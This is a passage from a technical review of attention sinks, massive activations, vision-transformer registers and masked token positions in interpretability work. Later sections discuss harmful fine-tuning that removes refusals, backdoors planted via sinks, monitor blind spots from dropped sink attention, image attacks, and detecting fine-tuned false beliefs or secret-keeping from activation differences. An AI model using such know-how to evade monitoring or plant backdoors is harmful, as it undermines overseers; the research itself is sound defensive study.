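Here h is the token's normalized vector and λₖ is a large constant. A normalized vector with 4,096 entries has length 64. If h points in a direction unrelated to s, then s · h is typically about 1, and so is its square. If the cosine similarity between h and s is 0.8, then s · h is about 51 and its square is about 2,600. All the spike coordinates share nearly the same s, so they spike together and in fixed proportions.

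A quadratic MLP makes spikes easy to produce but is not essential. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained models with linear MLPs and models with attention layers only. Spikes still formed, but they built up gradually over several layers and reached only about 700.

The first token can attend only to itself, so an early attention layer transforms it the same way in every prompt, turning its vector toward s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced spikes when placed first, but few of these tokens did so elsewhere. Periods and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so the network processes them much like a first token.

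Normalization then makes the spike tokens nearly identical. According to Sun, Chen and colleagues, the two spikes in Llama 2 7B average about 2,557 and −1,507, while a typical value is around 0.2. Normalization divides the vector by its root mean square, which is about 46. The spikes become about 55 and −32 and a typical value becomes 0.004, so little remains of what distinguished one spike token from another.

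A head scores a pair of tokens by comparing a query vector from one with a key vector from the other. Spike tokens enter the attention layer with nearly the same vector, so they have nearly the same key in every prompt. A head becomes a sink head if its queries are closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys and values are shorter than those of other tokens. The first token's high score therefore comes from the angle between its key and the query, and its short value vectors help keep the head's output small.

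The timing fits this account. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that in Llama 2 7B, attention to the first token and the length of that token's vector both jump at about layer 2. But timing alone can't show that the network needs the spike to form a sink.

### Setting spikes to zero or to their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what the spikes contribute by replacing them at the layer where they first appear, either with zero or with each spike's average over 100 texts.

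| Model | Spikes | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B | set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B | set to average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of activations of median size did no harm. The 7B model depends on very few values, since at most four activations in a text are massive.

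Replacing the spikes with either zeros or their averages erases whatever they might encode about the current text, but only the zeros also remove the spikes' constant value. Because the averages did no damage, the model must depend on that constant and not on the small variations around it. The standard deviation of the variations is about 6% of the larger spike in the 7B model and 1% in the 13B model.

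This mechanism may explain why setting the spikes to zero does so much harm. Without the spikes, normalization no longer shrinks the first token's other values, so the token loses its fixed key. Heads that would have been off then spread their attention over ordinary tokens and copy content that later layers don't normally receive.

A constant may not be a perfect substitute in every model. When Tuomi replaced the coordinates that carry massive activations with constants at layer 16 of Phi-2, the loss rose by 0.086 and the model's top prediction stayed the same 87% of the time. Removing the direction of the average activation at the same layer raised the loss by 0.493. These results do not contradict the Llama results, because Tuomi tested a different model on only 16 sentences, but they are a reason to repeat the comparison for each model.

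Sink tokens do contribute to the model's output. Sun, Chen and colleagues split a layer's attention output in Llama 2 7B into the part from the sink tokens and the part from all other tokens. The sink part was nearly identical for every token in the text and similar across texts, so it acts as a constant that the layer adds at every token. A researcher studying what information a head moves can ignore this constant, but a full account of the model's output should include it.

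### Sinks and directions that barely affect the output

Some interpretability methods judge a direction in the residual stream by its direct effect on the next-token scores. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the directions such methods are most likely to miss. He ranked directions by how much they affect the output of Llama 2's final matrix and called the weakest 5% "dark". He suspected that the model might use them to carry long-range information without disturbing the next prediction.

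The dark directions turned out to support the attention sink. In Llama 2 13B, an early MLP writes a very long vector to the first token, almost entirely in these directions. Filtering them out of the residual stream after that layer greatly increased the loss.

Two further experiments showed that the first token was responsible. In one, Cancedda swapped the filtered components between texts instead of deleting them. This scrambled them at every token except the first, whose vector is the same in every text because Llama 2's input always begins with the same start token. The dark directions then no longer had an unusual effect on the loss. In the other, Cancedda filtered only the first token, and the large increase in loss returned.

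The model still worked without many other directions as long as the attention sink remained intact. Removing 25% of all directions after layer 12, but keeping the dark ones, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. The model could also write a coherent passage about grizzly bears under similar filters, but it repeated short fragments when a filter disrupted the sink.

A method that ranks directions by their direct effect on the output would thus discard some that the model needs. The finding also fits the earlier suggestion that some dense SAE latents in the null space are connected with attention sinks, although Cancedda did not study SAEs.

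### Suppressing spikes and sinks separately

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model, each on 100 billion tokens, to test whether spikes and sinks depend on each other. Some variants changed the normalization. One normalized the output of each attention and MLP step, which limits how much a single step can add to the residual stream. Another replaced normalization with a function that squashes each value separately, so an extreme value could no longer shrink the others.

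Other variants gave each head a gate, a learned factor that scales the head's output. The gate either depended on the token's current vector or was the same for every input. In another variant, the researchers kept the architecture unchanged and computed the training loss only at positions far into the text. The sink ratio in the table is the share of heads that strongly attend to the first token.

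| Variant | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of outputs | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Squashing function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate that depends on the input | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Fixed gate | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss only from position 1,024 on | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The model with the squashing function had almost no spikes but more sinks than usual. Restricting the loss to later positions made sinks much rarer, while the largest spike grew tenfold. Spikes and sinks therefore don't require each other, although the standard design produces both. As defined in the first section, the spikes are architectural by-products.

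The gate results indicate that sinks give a head a way to switch off. Models formed few sinks when they had gates that respond to the input, which can switch a head off directly. The sinks remained in models with fixed gates, which can't do this.

In a related experiment, Sun, Chen and colleagues had already given each attention head in GPT-2 an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token, so that the head could direct spare attention there. The model performed as well as the original and formed no massive activations. Putting a dedicated sink token at the start of the input did not prevent these activations.

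As with outlier dimensions, training a model to work without spikes does not show that they can be safely removed from a model that has already been trained with them. These comparisons also mainly measure next-token prediction. Two models with equal perplexity may still differ in other abilities, such as following instructions or refusing harmful requests.

Weakening the spike token's influence in a trained model can slightly improve its performance. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked some coordinates of the attention input, starting from the layer where spikes emerge. This made the spike token's direction less rigid and weakened the sinks without eliminating them. In one test on a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points, which suggests that a sink's usual strength is not necessarily the best.

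### Why models learn sinks

Some researchers trace attention sinks to softmax, and others describe them as a way to switch heads off. The two explanations are compatible, because softmax forces a head to distribute all its attention among tokens even when the head has nothing useful to add.

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved this for a simple task. The model reads a start token followed by random content, with a trigger at one position. It must output the average of the content so far at the trigger and zero at every other position.

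The proof uses the fact that a token's value vector doesn't depend on which token attends to it. Suppose the head gives substantial weight to content tokens at a position where it should output zero. It must then map their content to nearly zero vectors, so it can't output their average at the trigger. The head must instead put the weight on a token without content. As the error goes to zero, a model with one attention layer must therefore give almost all its attention to the start token at every position except the trigger.

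For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also showed that ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to one, can solve the task perfectly without a sink. The theorem concerns a task in which softmax attention must do nothing most of the time, so it doesn't imply that every sink in a large model serves this purpose. The theorem is also compatible with the gated models, which have another way to produce a zero.

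Some heads in real models behave like the one in the proof. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends strongly to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. In this head, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

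Barbero and colleagues offer the broader explanation that sinks protect the model from over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens may become too similar to tell apart. In a toy example, two tokens have the values 0 and 8. If the later token moves halfway toward the earlier one at every layer, the difference between them after ten layers is about 0.008. If a sink absorbs most of the attention and the token moves only 5% of the way at each layer, the difference is still about 4.8.

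This account predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and Barbero and colleagues found both. By a strict threshold, 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B had a sink, compared with 78% in the 405B version. In small models they trained themselves, sinks were almost absent after training on 128-token texts and common after training on longer ones. They also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and the effect spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when the start token was removed. However, Gemma's input normally includes a start token, so some of that sensitivity may come from the unusual input.

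The results of Sun, Canziani and colleagues are harder to reconcile with over-mixing as the main cause. Sinks were rare in their model when the loss covered only positions from 1,024 on, although over-mixing should be a greater danger in long texts. With short contexts included, the sink ratio hardly changed when the maximum length rose from 256 to 4,096 tokens. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text by reducing the influence of distant tokens. Their models were much larger than those Barbero and colleagues trained, which may explain part of the disagreement. The gate experiments can't resolve this disagreement, because a head that a gate switches off doesn't mix tokens either.

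Another idea is that sink tokens store a summary of the context for other tokens to read. Clark and colleagues considered this for BERT's separators and doubted it. A separator that collected information about a passage should attend to many words in it, but each of BERT's separators directed more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other separator.

In models that read from left to right, the first token can't store a summary of the text, because it never attends to anything that follows it. A period further into the text could. But in Llama 2 7B, replacing the spikes with averages included those at the first period, and this did no harm. Normalization also leaves little else of a spike token's vector for later heads to read. (The question is more open for image models, where every patch can attend to all the others.)

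Switching heads off is the best-supported explanation for attention sinks. A proof supports it in a simple case, there are clear examples in real models, and most sinks disappear when gates provide another way to switch heads off. Avoiding over-mixing may be one reason models benefit from keeping many heads off.

### Origins in training

Softmax explains why models need a sink, but not how large the spikes become. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found that their size depends strongly on weight decay, which slightly shrinks a model's weights at every training step. When they continued training a small model from near the peak of its activations, the typical size of an activation kept rising without weight decay and fell with it. The peak of the massive activation was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay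 strength, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak.

The 7B models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues fit this pattern. Removing weight decay raised the largest spike from 3,818 to 12,275 and lowered the sink ratio from 46% to 34%. Training on twice as many tokens produced smaller spikes and more sinks. Spike size is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on sinks.

McClendon and colleagues also tested whether large values help during training. A token that many others attend to receives training signals from all of them. Normalization divides these signals by the root mean square of the token's vector, so a long vector protects the token from large updates. When the researchers removed individual large coordinates, the signal changed as this rule predicts. The change depended on the size of the whole vector, and the largest coordinate behaved like the other large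 ones.

Chance largely determines which coordinates carry the spikes. Three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds had no overlap among their three largest sink coordinates. In a run that McClendon and colleagues followed closely, the final three were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. A given model may still depend on its own set of coordinates.

### Models that use less softmax attention

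Many recent models replace some softmax layers with linear attention, which summarizes earlier tokens in a fixed amount of memory and needs less computation for long texts. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* that spikes in such models rise just before each softmax layer. In tests with 12 layers for every softmax layer, the largest value the sink token reached before the softmax layer came immediately before that layer in at least 99.4% of cases. When they trained models with the softmax layer at a different depth, the spike moved with it.

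The pattern also appeared in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters, including several from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. When softmax layers are closer together, the spikes have fewer layers in between over which to fade. In a model with softmax attention throughout, they merge into the long plateau familiar from Llama 2. This is good evidence that the spikes serve a function in softmax attention.

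Gates weakened the spikes in these hybrids but did not remove them. Qwen3.5's softmax layers have such gates, which may be one reason Chen and colleagues measured relatively small maximum activations in that family. When Su and colleagues deleted the four largest spike coordinates before each softmax layer in hybrids, average accuracy fell by 22 to 64% of its original value. Deletion alone can't show whether the models need these values as constants or as information, as the comparison of zeros and averages in Llama 2 showed.

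Su and colleagues also extended the spikes through the linear layers between softmax layers, without retraining. This raised average scores on retrieval tasks by 1 to 13%. Shi and colleagues had improved performance by weakening the spike token's influence, so the best strength for that influence probably depends on the model and the task.

### Sinks and safety

The most direct evidence that sinks matter for safety comes from work on harmful fine-tuning, in which a customer's training data makes a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. In *Surgery* (2026), Liu, Lin and colleagues compared how strongly each head attends to the sink on two kinds of text. Both contain harmful requests, but one has harmful answers and the other has refusals. For each head h they computed

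dₕ = αₕ(harmful answers) − αₕ(refusals)

where αₕ is the average attention that other tokens give to the sink. About half of the heads had a positive difference and half a negative one. As the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data rose from zero to a half, the number of heads with a positive difference increased from 553 to 580 in one experiment.

The defense adds a penalty during fine-tuning for every head with a positive difference. If a head gives the sink 70% of its attention on harmful answers and 60% on refusals, the penalty pushes the two figures closer together. The defense reduced harmful output more than six earlier defenses did, by 5 to 11% on average, with similar accuracy on the customer's own task.

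These results show that attention to the sink differs between harmful answers and refusals, but not that sinks cause either. The two kinds of answer also differ in wording and probably in length, which could affect the heads. Some of the penalty's benefit may come from the harmful and refusal examples it adds to every training step. Liu, Lin and colleagues also tried to establish a cause by switching off heads with a positive difference, but they describe the outcome inconsistently, as less harmful behavior in a heading and more in the text below it. Other researchers have found that attackers can exploit attention sinks to plant backdoors.

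Even without a causal link, the results are a reason to keep sink attention when monitoring a model. In the ten-token example, the head gave 98% of its attention to the first token and 0.24% to each of the others. If a monitor drops the first token and rescales the remaining weights to add up to one, each of the other nine tokens gets 11%, the same as if a fully active head had spread its attention evenly over them. A monitor could avoid this confusion by recording each head's attention to the sink separately.

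## High-norm patches in vision models

Vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, also produce a few tokens with extreme values. Each token represents a small patch of the image, and in many models a few patches have activation vectors whose length, or norm, is about ten times that of the rest. These patches appear as bright specks in pictures of the model's attention. Researchers first treated them as a defect, but later found that they contain information about the whole image. Many models now have spare tokens that take over this role, which cleans up the pictures but keeps the computation in the model.

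### Specks in the background

A vision transformer cuts an image into equal square patches and turns each into a vector. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Most models add a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. The layers then work much as they do in a language model, except that every token can attend to every other.

An attention map shows how much attention the class token gives to each patch in the last layer. DINO, a 2021 model trained without labels, produced maps that often outlined the main object. The LOST algorithm used DINO's features to find objects without human annotations. DINO's successor, DINOv2, did well on other tasks but poorly with LOST, and its attention maps had bright specks in plain background.

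People read the map as a guide to which parts of the image matter, which assumes that a patch's vector still describes the patch. Under that assumption, it was reasonable to call the specks a defect, because blank background should not matter much.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) report in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that most patch vectors in the largest DINOv2 model had a length below 100, but 2.37% were longer than 150. These high-norm patches emerged around layer 15 of 40 and only after the first third of training. They occurred where a patch closely resembled its neighbors, and more often near the image border than in the center. Only the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes had them. OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DeiT-III, which learns from labeled images, had them at smaller model sizes too.

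Darcet and colleagues then trained probes on single tokens from the largest DINOv2 model. The table shows how often the probes were right.

| What the probe predicts | Class token | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The patch's own position | not tested | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Type of aircraft | 87.3% | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car | 91.5% | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| Type of scene | 78.6% | 37.7% | 78.5% |
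| Object class (ImageNet) | 86.0% | 65.8% | 69.0% |

A probe reconstructed a patch's pixels less accurately from a high-norm vector than from an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model discards the local content of patches that add little information and reuses them to store information about the whole image.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed the pattern in the largest DINOv2 model. In their ImageNet test the gap was wider, with 68.3% for high-norm patches and 50.0% for ordinary ones. The pattern did not hold in PVT, which lowers the image's resolution from stage to stage. There, high-norm patches could be used to predict their position perfectly but were worse than ordinary patches for identifying objects. A high norm alone therefore doesn't show what a token contains.

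Baxevanakis and colleagues also found specks in the attention maps of DINOv2-L at patches whose final vectors were not unusually long. They concluded that high attention and high norm are separate properties. However, some of these vectors may have been long when they began to attract attention and then shrunk in later layers. Another study of DINOv2-L found that the largest norms fell in the last layer.

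### Registers added in training

Darcet and colleagues gave the model extra input tokens, called registers, that did not correspond to any part of the image. The model learned the registers' starting values during training and discarded their outputs at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible specks. The researchers used four in most experiments, which increased computation by less than 2%.

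No patch in the retrained DINOv2 model had an extreme norm. ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and the model also did slightly better at labeling regions of an image and estimating depth. The share of images in which LOST correctly located an object rose from 35.3% to 55.4% on one standard dataset, still below the 61.9% reported for the original DINO. For OpenCLIP, the share fell from 38.8% to 37.1%. LOST used OpenCLIP's value vectors, which hardly showed the specks in the first place.

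In models with registers, the high-norm vectors appeared in the registers instead of the patches. A probe classifying aircraft types scored 73.3% on high-norm patches in a model without registers and 71.1% on the register in a model with one. It scored about 15% on ordinary patches in both models. The registers thus took over the role of the high-norm patches, and the other patches changed little.

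### An extra token without training

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, and it doesn't reveal what causes the high norms. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues looked for the cause in models that were already trained. In a version of OpenCLIP, the high norms appeared right after the MLP in layer 6. The researchers averaged each neuron's activation at high-norm patches over many images and found that fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active at those patches. They called these register neurons.

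To test whether the register neurons determine where high-norm patches appear, Jiang and colleagues copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the attention moved to the chosen patch. The researchers could also arrange the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart. Random neurons did not have this effect, even when set to the register neurons' activation values.

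They then added one token filled with zeros and moved the activity into it. In DINOv2-L, this untrained register worked about as well as four trained ones.

| Measure | No registers | Four trained registers | One untrained register |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Overlap with labeled regions | 48.2% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Error in estimated depth | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
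| Objects located by LOST | 32.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% |

The specks also disappeared from the attention maps. When Jiang and colleagues used OpenCLIP's maps to separate objects from background, the cleaned maps raised the overlap with the correct outline from 34.7% to 40.0% but lowered the share of correctly classified pixels from 76.0% to 74.2%.

Moving the register neurons' activity elsewhere was harmless, but setting the neurons to zero without moving the activity lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. This is the best evidence that the model needs the computation behind the high-norm patches, although it doesn't need it to happen in any particular patch.

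### What the registers hold

Deletion may do damage because the model needs the large values as a constant, as Llama 2 needs its spikes, or because it needs the information about the image. Vision models seem to use registers for both. Jiang and colleagues approximated the effect of four trained registers on the other tokens with a single token that kept only the registers' largest values. The cosine similarity was 0.83, so large values probably account for most of the effect but not all.

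Registers can also take on different roles. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes image generators in which probes identified an image's class with about 90% accuracy from some registers and about 2% from others. The probes were least accurate on the registers with the longest vectors. In these models, at least, the registers that absorb extreme values are not the ones that store information about the image.

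In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on a DINOv2 model with four registers. Hundreds of latents fired only on registers, and many of those they inspected responded to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, lens effects or artistic style. Only one latent fired exclusively on the class token. DINOv2 models of this size have no high-norm patches even without registers, so some of this content may exist only because the registers gave the model somewhere to store it.

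Programs that rebuild images from DINOv2's patch vectors usually discard the registers. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, kept them and got more accurate reconstructions, partly because the colors were closer to the original. When they gradually replaced the registers with those of another image and left the patches unchanged, the brightness of the reconstruction changed in the expected direction in 19 of 20 cases. The patches may still contain the same information in a form that is harder to extract.

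In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) removed the five most active SAE latents from a small DINOv2 model's registers, which lowered the similarity to the original representation by 48%. The same edit to high-norm patches in a model without registers lowered it by only 0.3%, and they concluded that registers matter far more. But removing the least active register latents lowered it by almost as much (47%), so the content of the latents can hardly explain the drop. The "high-norm" patches were also just the 2.37% with the largest norms, in a model too small to have real outliers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the patches that Darcet and colleagues studied.

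### Models that combine images and text

Many chatbots that accept images use a vision transformer to turn the image into tokens, which a language model processes alongside the text. Two studies of LLaVA-1.5, which works this way, reached opposite conclusions about its high-norm tokens.

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, used the language model to translate image tokens into words. For pictures of cats, high-norm tokens mostly produced words related to cats, while ordinary tokens produced far fewer such words. The model did well on questions about the whole image when the high-norm tokens were its only visual input. Removing those tokens improved its answers to questions about details.

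*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that high-norm tokens were nearly identical across images, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Removing them changed the average benchmark score only from 52.7 to 52.8. Fan and colleagues concluded that the tokens are redundant placeholders without meaningful information about the image.

The similarity result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a few extreme coordinates can dominate cosine similarity, as outlier dimensions do in language models. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) reports this problem in DINOv2's registers. The largest-norm register had an average similarity of 0.9989 between images, but a few coordinates caused this, and normalization shrinks them before the attention step. The rest of the vector can still differ from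 image to image.

The removal test is stronger, but it shows only that the other tokens are sufficient for these benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result with a related model. They moved the high-norm activity into an extra token that they did not pass to the language model, and the average over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. Most likely, high-norm tokens describe the image but mostly repeat what other tokens contain.

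Studies disagree about how much the language model uses high-norm tokens. Luo and colleagues measured about seven times as much attention on each high-norm token as on an ordinary one, but Fan and colleagues report that the language model largely ignores high-norm tokens. The two groups used different cutoffs for a high norm, 100 and 75, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### What a clean map leaves out

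With registers, the attention output for the class token has two parts:

o = Σ aᵢvᵢ (patches) + Σ aⱼvⱼ (registers)

Here a is the attention that the class token gives to another token, and v is the vector it receives from that token. An attention map shows only the weights on the patches. If the registers receive 80% of the attention, the map shows how the remaining 20% is distributed, and a reader can't tell from it that most of the attention is missing.

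Lappe and Giese measured this effect by blocking the last layer's attention to either the patches or the registers. In the two smaller DINOv2 models, the patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly. In the largest, the registers alone came closer than the patches alone. For one image with a clean attention map, the output from the patches alone had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the normal output, so the map explained almost nothing about the model's representation of that image.

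Removing the registers would not solve this, because the attention map without them was also incomplete. In the largest model without registers, the class token's final vector came mainly from its own earlier value in the residual stream, and the last layer's attention to patches added little. The specks in that map did show, however, that the model was doing something other than recognizing local content.

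A cleaner map does not always locate objects better. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lay inside the box around the main object. The rate was 42.7% for an ordinary vision transformer, 41.5% for one with registers, and 68.4% for an older convolutional network. Registers removed the extreme norms, but information about the object still spread into the background. *Object Context Leaves a Halo* (2026) reports a related effect in DINOv2 with registers. When the surroundings of a background patch changed, its vector changed 8 to 20% more if the patch was within about 16 pixels of an object than if it was far away.

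Registers are thus a good choice for finding objects with a method like LOST. Anyone explaining the model's output should also report how much attention goes to the registers and what they contribute. This is becoming more important as more models use registers. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, includes four by default, and *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses them to exchange information between images and keeps them for later tasks.

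### High-norm tokens and safety

Safety-related experiments on these tokens have mainly concerned attacks that fool image models, not whether the tokens contain safety-relevant information. In a typographic attack, someone writes a misleading word on an object, and the model names the word instead of the object. Jiang and colleagues used register neurons to move the high norms onto the patches with the writing. The attack's success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the text with a plain color. This confirms that a patch loses its local content when it becomes a high-norm patch. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) found that attacks that slightly change an image's pixels exploit massive activations, and that extra tokens trained for defense learn to restore these activations.

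A more direct test would train probes to detect, for example, violence or hidden instructions in an image, and compare how well they perform on high-norm patches, registers, ordinary patches and the class token. Discarding the registers probably loses little information about the main object in an image. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that adding the registers did not clearly improve a classifier that already had the class token and the average patch. The risk is greater for properties such as lighting, blur and style, which could help a monitor recognize a manipulated photograph. Losing local content could also matter if a model reuses a nearly plain background patch that contains faint text.

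## Token positions left out of the data

Researchers often remove whole token positions before they train or test an interpretability tool, usually padding, the first token of a text, or special tokens. Most of these exclusions have a good statistical reason, and they probably do little harm in studies of ordinary text. But since 2025 researchers have found readable traces of a model's fine-tuning in the first few tokens of text unrelated to that fine-tuning, and clear signals of harmfulness and refusal at chat template tokens.

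### Which positions researchers drop

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the SAEs for Gemma 2 in which Sun and colleagues later looked for dense latents. Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAEs on every token except the start token, the end token and padding (filler that brings the texts in a batch to the same length). They masked the same tokens in their evaluations, as McDougall and colleagues later did for Gemma Scope 2.

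For the chat version of Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues wrapped ordinary documents in the chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking. The tokens that introduce the user's message came before each document, and the tokens that introduce the model's reply came after it. The researchers left the opening tokens out of training because they are the same in every document and their activation vectors are much longer than the rest.

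In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) took 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and kept only the tokens after position 200, about 247,000 in all. Lieberum and colleagues had found that early tokens are easier to reconstruct. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction error starts near zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens, and in the residual stream it keeps rising slowly after that. Engels and colleagues left out the early tokens to study the error without this effect of position, and did not claim that those tokens contain nothing of interest.

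Other projects remove less. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) drops only the first position, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens yields 2,047 activations. Qwen Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, leaves out activations with extreme norms at any position.

### How one token can dominate the loss

Suppose a sequence has 1,024 tokens, and the activation vector has length 100 at one token and length 1 at the other 1,023. An SAE's loss adds up squared errors, so a token's weight depends on its squared length. The long token's share of the total is

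100² / (100² + 1,023 × 1²) = 10,000 / 11,023 ≈ 0.91

An SAE that reconstructed only this token and output zeros for every other token would account for 91% of the total squared length. A squared-error loss would therefore mostly measure the error on this token, at least until the SAE could reconstruct it almost exactly. In a sequence of 128 tokens, the share would be 99%.

The long token would also effectively increase the sparsity penalty on all other tokens. Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations by one fixed number, chosen so that the average squared length is 1. With the long token in the data, the average squared length before division is 11,023 / 1,024 ≈ 10.8. Dividing makes squared errors on ordinary tokens 10.8 times smaller, but the penalty λ for each active latent stays the same. A latent would therefore have to reduce the unscaled squared error on an ordinary token by about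 11 times as much to offset its penalty.

Researchers lose little information about the text when they drop the first token, because its extreme values mainly serve the attention sink. But dropping it does not always remove all the massive activations. Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance along the single strongest direction, which massive activations create. Leaving out the first position cut this share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A filter that drops tokens with unusually large norms can also catch extreme tokens at other positions. The Qwen Scope team did not publish its cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of activations in the early and middle layers they tested.

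With those activations included, the Qwen Scope SAEs' share of unexplained variance was 92 to 220 times as large outside the strongest direction as it was overall. Without them, the two shares were almost equal. In this case, the filter made the overall score a far better measure of how well the SAEs reconstruct activations on ordinary tokens.

Researchers can also keep the extreme tokens and reduce their influence. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale each token's vector separately, so that no token counts for more because its vector is long. Delisle and Tan removed the strongest direction from the activations, trained the SAE on the remainder, and added the direction back to the output. Error outside that direction fell by 0.8 to 33.9%, depending on the model. One likely reason is that, at tokens with massive activations, ordinary SAEs had used about 63 of the 64 latents allowed per token on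 the strongest direction.

An SAE trained without the start token may reconstruct it badly. This matters when researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's output to measure how much worse the model performs. Llama 2 failed completely when researchers set its few activation spikes to zero, and a poor reconstruction of the start token could do similar damage. The safe procedure is to keep the original activation at every position excluded from the SAE's training data.

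A mask can also make a live latent look dead. In SAEs for Llama 3.1, Delisle and Tan found 62 latents that fire almost only at the start token. If researchers train on that token but mask it when they count firings, they will record most of these latents as dead or nearly dead.

### Traces of fine-tuning in the first tokens

Fine-tuning can leave information in these early positions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text and subtracted the activations in the middle layer:

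δⱼ = hⱼ(after) − hⱼ(before)

Here j is the position in the text. They averaged δⱼ over all samples for each of the first five positions. This cancels most of what is specific to one text and leaves the shift that fine-tuning causes in every text.

They studied 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false claims from synthetic documents, such as wrong instructions for baking a cake. Six had been trained on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, which also makes a model misbehave on other subjects. Another six had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

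To turn the averaged differences into words, Minder and colleagues inserted them into a prompt that makes a model name the concept represented at a certain token. They then had a language model judge which of the 20 most likely words related to the fine-tuning data. At the best position, the share judged to be related was 20 to 80%, depending on the model and the kind of training. For the model with a preference for cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

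The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the differences to its activations while it answered 20 unrelated prompts. They scaled the differences by the largest multiple that still gave coherent text, and the answers resembled the fine-tuning data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

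Minder and colleagues then tested whether an agent could work out the subject of the training data without knowing the data itself. They gave a GPT-5 agent the lists of words and one steered and one normal answer to each of the 20 prompts. Some versions of the agent could also question the original and fine-tuned models. Control agents received only normal answers and could ask questions. Another language model graded each agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually required the right general subject, and higher grades required details.

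| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did better when it had the differences but no questions than when it had 50 questions but not the differences. The control agents did well mainly on the guessing-game models, which openly reveal that they are playing a game.

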